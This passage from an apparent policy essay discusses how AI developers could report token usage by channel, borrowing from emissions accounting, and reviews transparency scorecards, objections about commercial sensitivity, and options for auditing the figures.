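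A similar reconciliation for Google in May 2026 might start with 3,200 trillion tokens a month. Subtracting about 821 trillion for the APIs and 90 trillion for staff tools would leave 2,289 trillion for Search, the Gemini app and everything else. Outsiders can already do this subtraction, but they can't be sure that the 3,200 trillion includes the other two figures. Google could settle that by publishing the table.

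The accounting rule depends on an official measure, such as revenue, which accounting standards define. No standard defines a token total. Billed tokens are probably the best substitute, because customers check the resulting invoices and auditors check the resulting revenue. They exclude free and internal use, so a company would start with billed tokens and add those two categories to reach its total.

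The rule on unofficial profit measures also doesn't cover operating statistics such as users or tokens. But under SEC guidance from 2020, a company that discusses such a metric in its filings should define it, explain how it calculates it, and disclose any change of method that matters to investors. The guidance covers the management discussion in filings, so it may not apply to a number announced at a developer conference.

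Emissions accounting offers a better model for resold calls. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard, a company's Scope 1 emissions come from what it burns itself, Scope 2 from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from the rest of its supply chain and the use of its products. The same tonne of carbon dioxide from a gas plant can appear in the plant's Scope 1 and a data centre's Scope 2, but adding up only Scope 1 across companies avoids double counting. Reporting a developer's own models and the models it resells on separate lines would prevent double counting in the same way. The protocol also has a restatement rule, which requires companies to recalculate their base-year emissions after a merger or a significant change of method.

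According to the white paper on AI emissions, a business's use of AI it buys generally belongs in Scope 3, whether it buys from the developer or through a cloud, so switching suppliers doesn't move the emissions to a different part of its report. The white paper also proposes a separate line for training emissions, because there is no agreed way to spread them over a model's lifetime. Internal use could get its own line too, because people disagree about whether it counts as use or development.

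Two more of its ideas would carry over. It grades each estimate by whether the underlying data are spending alone, token volumes, or figures from the provider. It also calls for emissions to be calculated using both the average local electricity grid and the electricity the company has contracted to buy. Companies could similarly report revenue both before and after partner fees.

Written rules don't guarantee comparable numbers. According to the white paper, published estimates of the energy used by one AI query differ by several orders of magnitude, partly because researchers draw different boundaries. One outside estimate put a medium-length Gemini prompt at 1.6 to 2.2 watt-hours, while Google's study put the median prompt at 0.24 watt-hours.

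The white paper argues from such gaps that providers would gain from disclosure, because outsiders tend to overestimate their emissions. This argument applies poorly to usage, because a company may be happy for outsiders to overestimate how much people use its models.

### What the current scorecards find

The Transparency Index has five indicators on usage data: the channels for which a developer has usage data, the amount of use, the categories of use, the policy on keeping and deleting data, and use by country. The 13 companies scored 25% on average.

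| Score on usage data | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Writer |
| 80% | IBM |
| 60% | Anthropic |
| 20% | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Midjourney, OpenAI |
| 0% | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI |

Google probably scored zero because the index scores each company on one flagship model, while the token totals Google regularly announces cover all its models at once. Writer got a perfect score even though, according to the paper, no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM sell mainly to businesses and disclosed that they lack data from the companies that deploy their models. They could probably earn points for that disclosure under the index's rule, so a high score can mean that a company admitted it lacked usage data.

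Companies are much more willing to name their distribution channels than to say how much use each one gets. Nine of the 13 disclose their top five channels, but the companies averaged 29% on the indicators covering each product's monthly users, the split between consumers and enterprises, and the largest enterprise and government customers.

These scores describe companies' disclosures in 2025, before Anthropic's filing and most of its data on API use. According to Stanford CRFM, 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024, so the researchers wrote the reports for Anthropic and five others from public information.

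Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more favourable. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. Its two researchers reviewed more than 150 documents and rated the progress of 13 organisations, nine of which are also in the Transparency Index. They divided four practices into 19 activities, according to Smith (2026) in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. They rated the leading organisations' progress on sharing usage information "significant", the highest rating for any of the four practices.

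The two results are compatible, because Partnership on AI rated progress over a year and the index scored what companies disclosed at one time. A company that goes from publishing nothing to publishing one study has made significant progress and may still score poorly. The rating for the rest of the field is less clear, because one table on the report's web page gives it as "limited" and another as "moderate", with no explanation.

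Partnership on AI's earlier guide, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, lists a model's inputs and outputs and its use by geography, sector and use case as examples of usage information. A provider could publish all of that for its chat app alone. The breakdown would look thorough, but readers would still need its boundary and coverage to know which usage it described.

Requiring companies to discuss a subject without specifying which numbers they must report may not help much. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports of UK listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports had risk disclosures that the researchers rated substantive, meaning they described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named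 systems or measurable targets.

The 4.3% is probably a little low. Each report was rated by how most of its passages were rated, so a report with one detailed passage and several vague ones counted as vague. One person also wrote the human labels used to check the model. But the gap between 41% and 4% is too wide for these problems to explain most of it. The same companies would probably write similarly vague paragraphs about AI use if a law required them only to "describe" it.

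The study also handles a problem of units in a simple way, by publishing the rate for both reports and companies. Some companies filed several documents in a year, so the 2025 data contain 1,561 reports from 884 companies. The rate was 41.2% of reports and 41.6% of companies, so readers can see that the choice of unit barely mattered that year. It mattered more in the incomplete 2026 data, where the rate was 66.4% of reports and 72.0% of companies.

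### Objections

Companies' most common objection is that the figures are commercially sensitive. In the Transparency Index, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google sometimes gave more specific reasons. For example, it argued that rivals could combine several technical numbers to work out how it builds models, and it cited the difficulty of measurement for some questions about distribution channels. These answers are better because someone can assess each one.

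Rivals could learn something about prices and costs from exact volumes by channel, but a wide range can be almost as useful to readers. Anthropic's shares for November 2025 allow computing to be anywhere from 36% to 52% of combined Claude.ai and API use. If Anthropic disclosed just that the API carried 60% to 80% of the records, that range would narrow to about 46% to 49%.

A company could also publish an index in which its total use in some starting quarter equals 100. Taking the invented developer from earlier:

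| Channel (invented figures) | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 40 | 44 |
| First-party API | 30 | 45 |
| Cloud resale | 20 | 36 |
| Internal use | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 150 |

The table shows that total use grew by half and that internal use grew fastest, without revealing any volumes. A study of the app and the first-party API covered 70% of use in the first quarter but only 59% in the second. All the channels have to share one starting point, because separate indexes that each began at 100 would hide each channel's share of use. OpenAI's study of organisations published indexed growth for ChatGPT Enterprise alone, so it can't show how large that product is relative to the others. The method also fails to hide volumes if the company has already announced the volume of one channel, since anyone could then calculate the rest.

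Such a company could publish its figures a year late instead. Anthropic's monthly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so a rival could learn very little about its current costs from year-old volumes. Researchers could still use them to correct older studies. For people who need the numbers sooner, Chan and colleagues suggest sharing some sensitive measures only with outside auditors or key government decision-makers.

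Some companies disclose far more than others, which the Transparency Index treats as evidence that openness is largely a choice. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall. The inference is reasonable but limited, because IBM sells to businesses that ask for such information and doesn't compete with OpenAI for hundreds of millions of consumers. Its score doesn't show that the largest developers could disclose as much without a greater disadvantage.

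Customer privacy is a smaller obstacle, because a channel's token total reveals nothing about any one person unless the channel has very few customers. If a restricted release has ten users and one of them accounts for most of the traffic, the total nearly reveals that customer's use. Statistical agencies have long withheld or merged such cells when they publish data on industries with few firms. Partnership on AI also concludes that providers which host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. Where a contract forbids keeping the content, the provider can still report what share of its tokens the contract covers, so readers know how much a study of tasks left out.

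Security is a reason to withhold details of safeguards, but not whether they were on. A developer can report that a score came from a model with its classifiers on, and that another model answered 9% of the questions, without explaining how the classifiers work. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index already describe how they protect their model weights from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators.

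Reporting should take large providers only modest effort, since they already meter tokens for billing. Most of the work is agreeing on definitions across different teams' products and recalculating old figures. Smaller companies have fewer people to do this, and one company that declined to take part in the index said its team was too busy. Exempting companies below a size threshold would leave out little of the total.

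Automation may also reduce the work of checking. The index's researchers had an AI agent search for public information on the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. On average per company, it found additional information on 13 indicators and missed information that the researchers had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, and experts had to sort through its results.

It is harder to stop companies from gaming the figures. If investors reward token growth, a company can make its models reason at greater length or send free users to a wordier model. If regulators worry about internal use, it can classify internal agents as product testing. Publishing several units together helps, because longer reasoning raises tokens but not requests, users or revenue. A written definition also helps, because to reclassify usage a company would have to break the definition or announce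 a change.

Reports can also improve without any change in behaviour. Companies that wrote their own reports for the Transparency Index scored about twice as high as companies whose reports the researchers wrote. Some of that gap comes from private information that only the company could add, and some from a greater willingness to disclose. On six indicators that depend on public material, where writing the report should matter least, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others averaged 3.5. IBM copied the format of the researchers' example answers in almost every response. Similar copying in usage reports would let readers compare companies line by line.

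### Who could check the figures

Existing accounting firms could do much of the checking. They already test revenue figures and the billing systems behind them, so they could extend that work to billed tokens. Their usual audit opinion covers only the financial statements, so a company would have to hire them separately to check usage.

Auditors could check cloud resale figures by comparing the developer's sales records with the reseller's, if they had access to both. Customers can check their own part of a total against their invoices and API logs. Independent testers can check scores if the developer gives the exact settings, but only for models they can access. Internal use is the hardest to audit because nobody outside the company holds a second set of records, so an inspector would have to work inside it, as METR did at four developers in early 2026.

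The closest existing legal check on a usage figure is the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets regulators ask a platform or search engine to explain and substantiate how it calculated its average monthly users in the EU. That power would cover ChatGPT search, but not token totals, API traffic or worldwide user counts.

Laws on AI audits seem unlikely to ensure that usage figures are audited. The audits that Illinois requires appear to concern safety, and an auditor can judge whether a developer follows its safety plan without testing its usage figures. California has created a registry of AI auditors, but other rules or contracts have to determine what those auditors examine. A safety audit could involve checking usage indirectly, because an auditor checking whether a developer had followed the California and New York rules on extensive internal use would need to know how much internal use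 there was.
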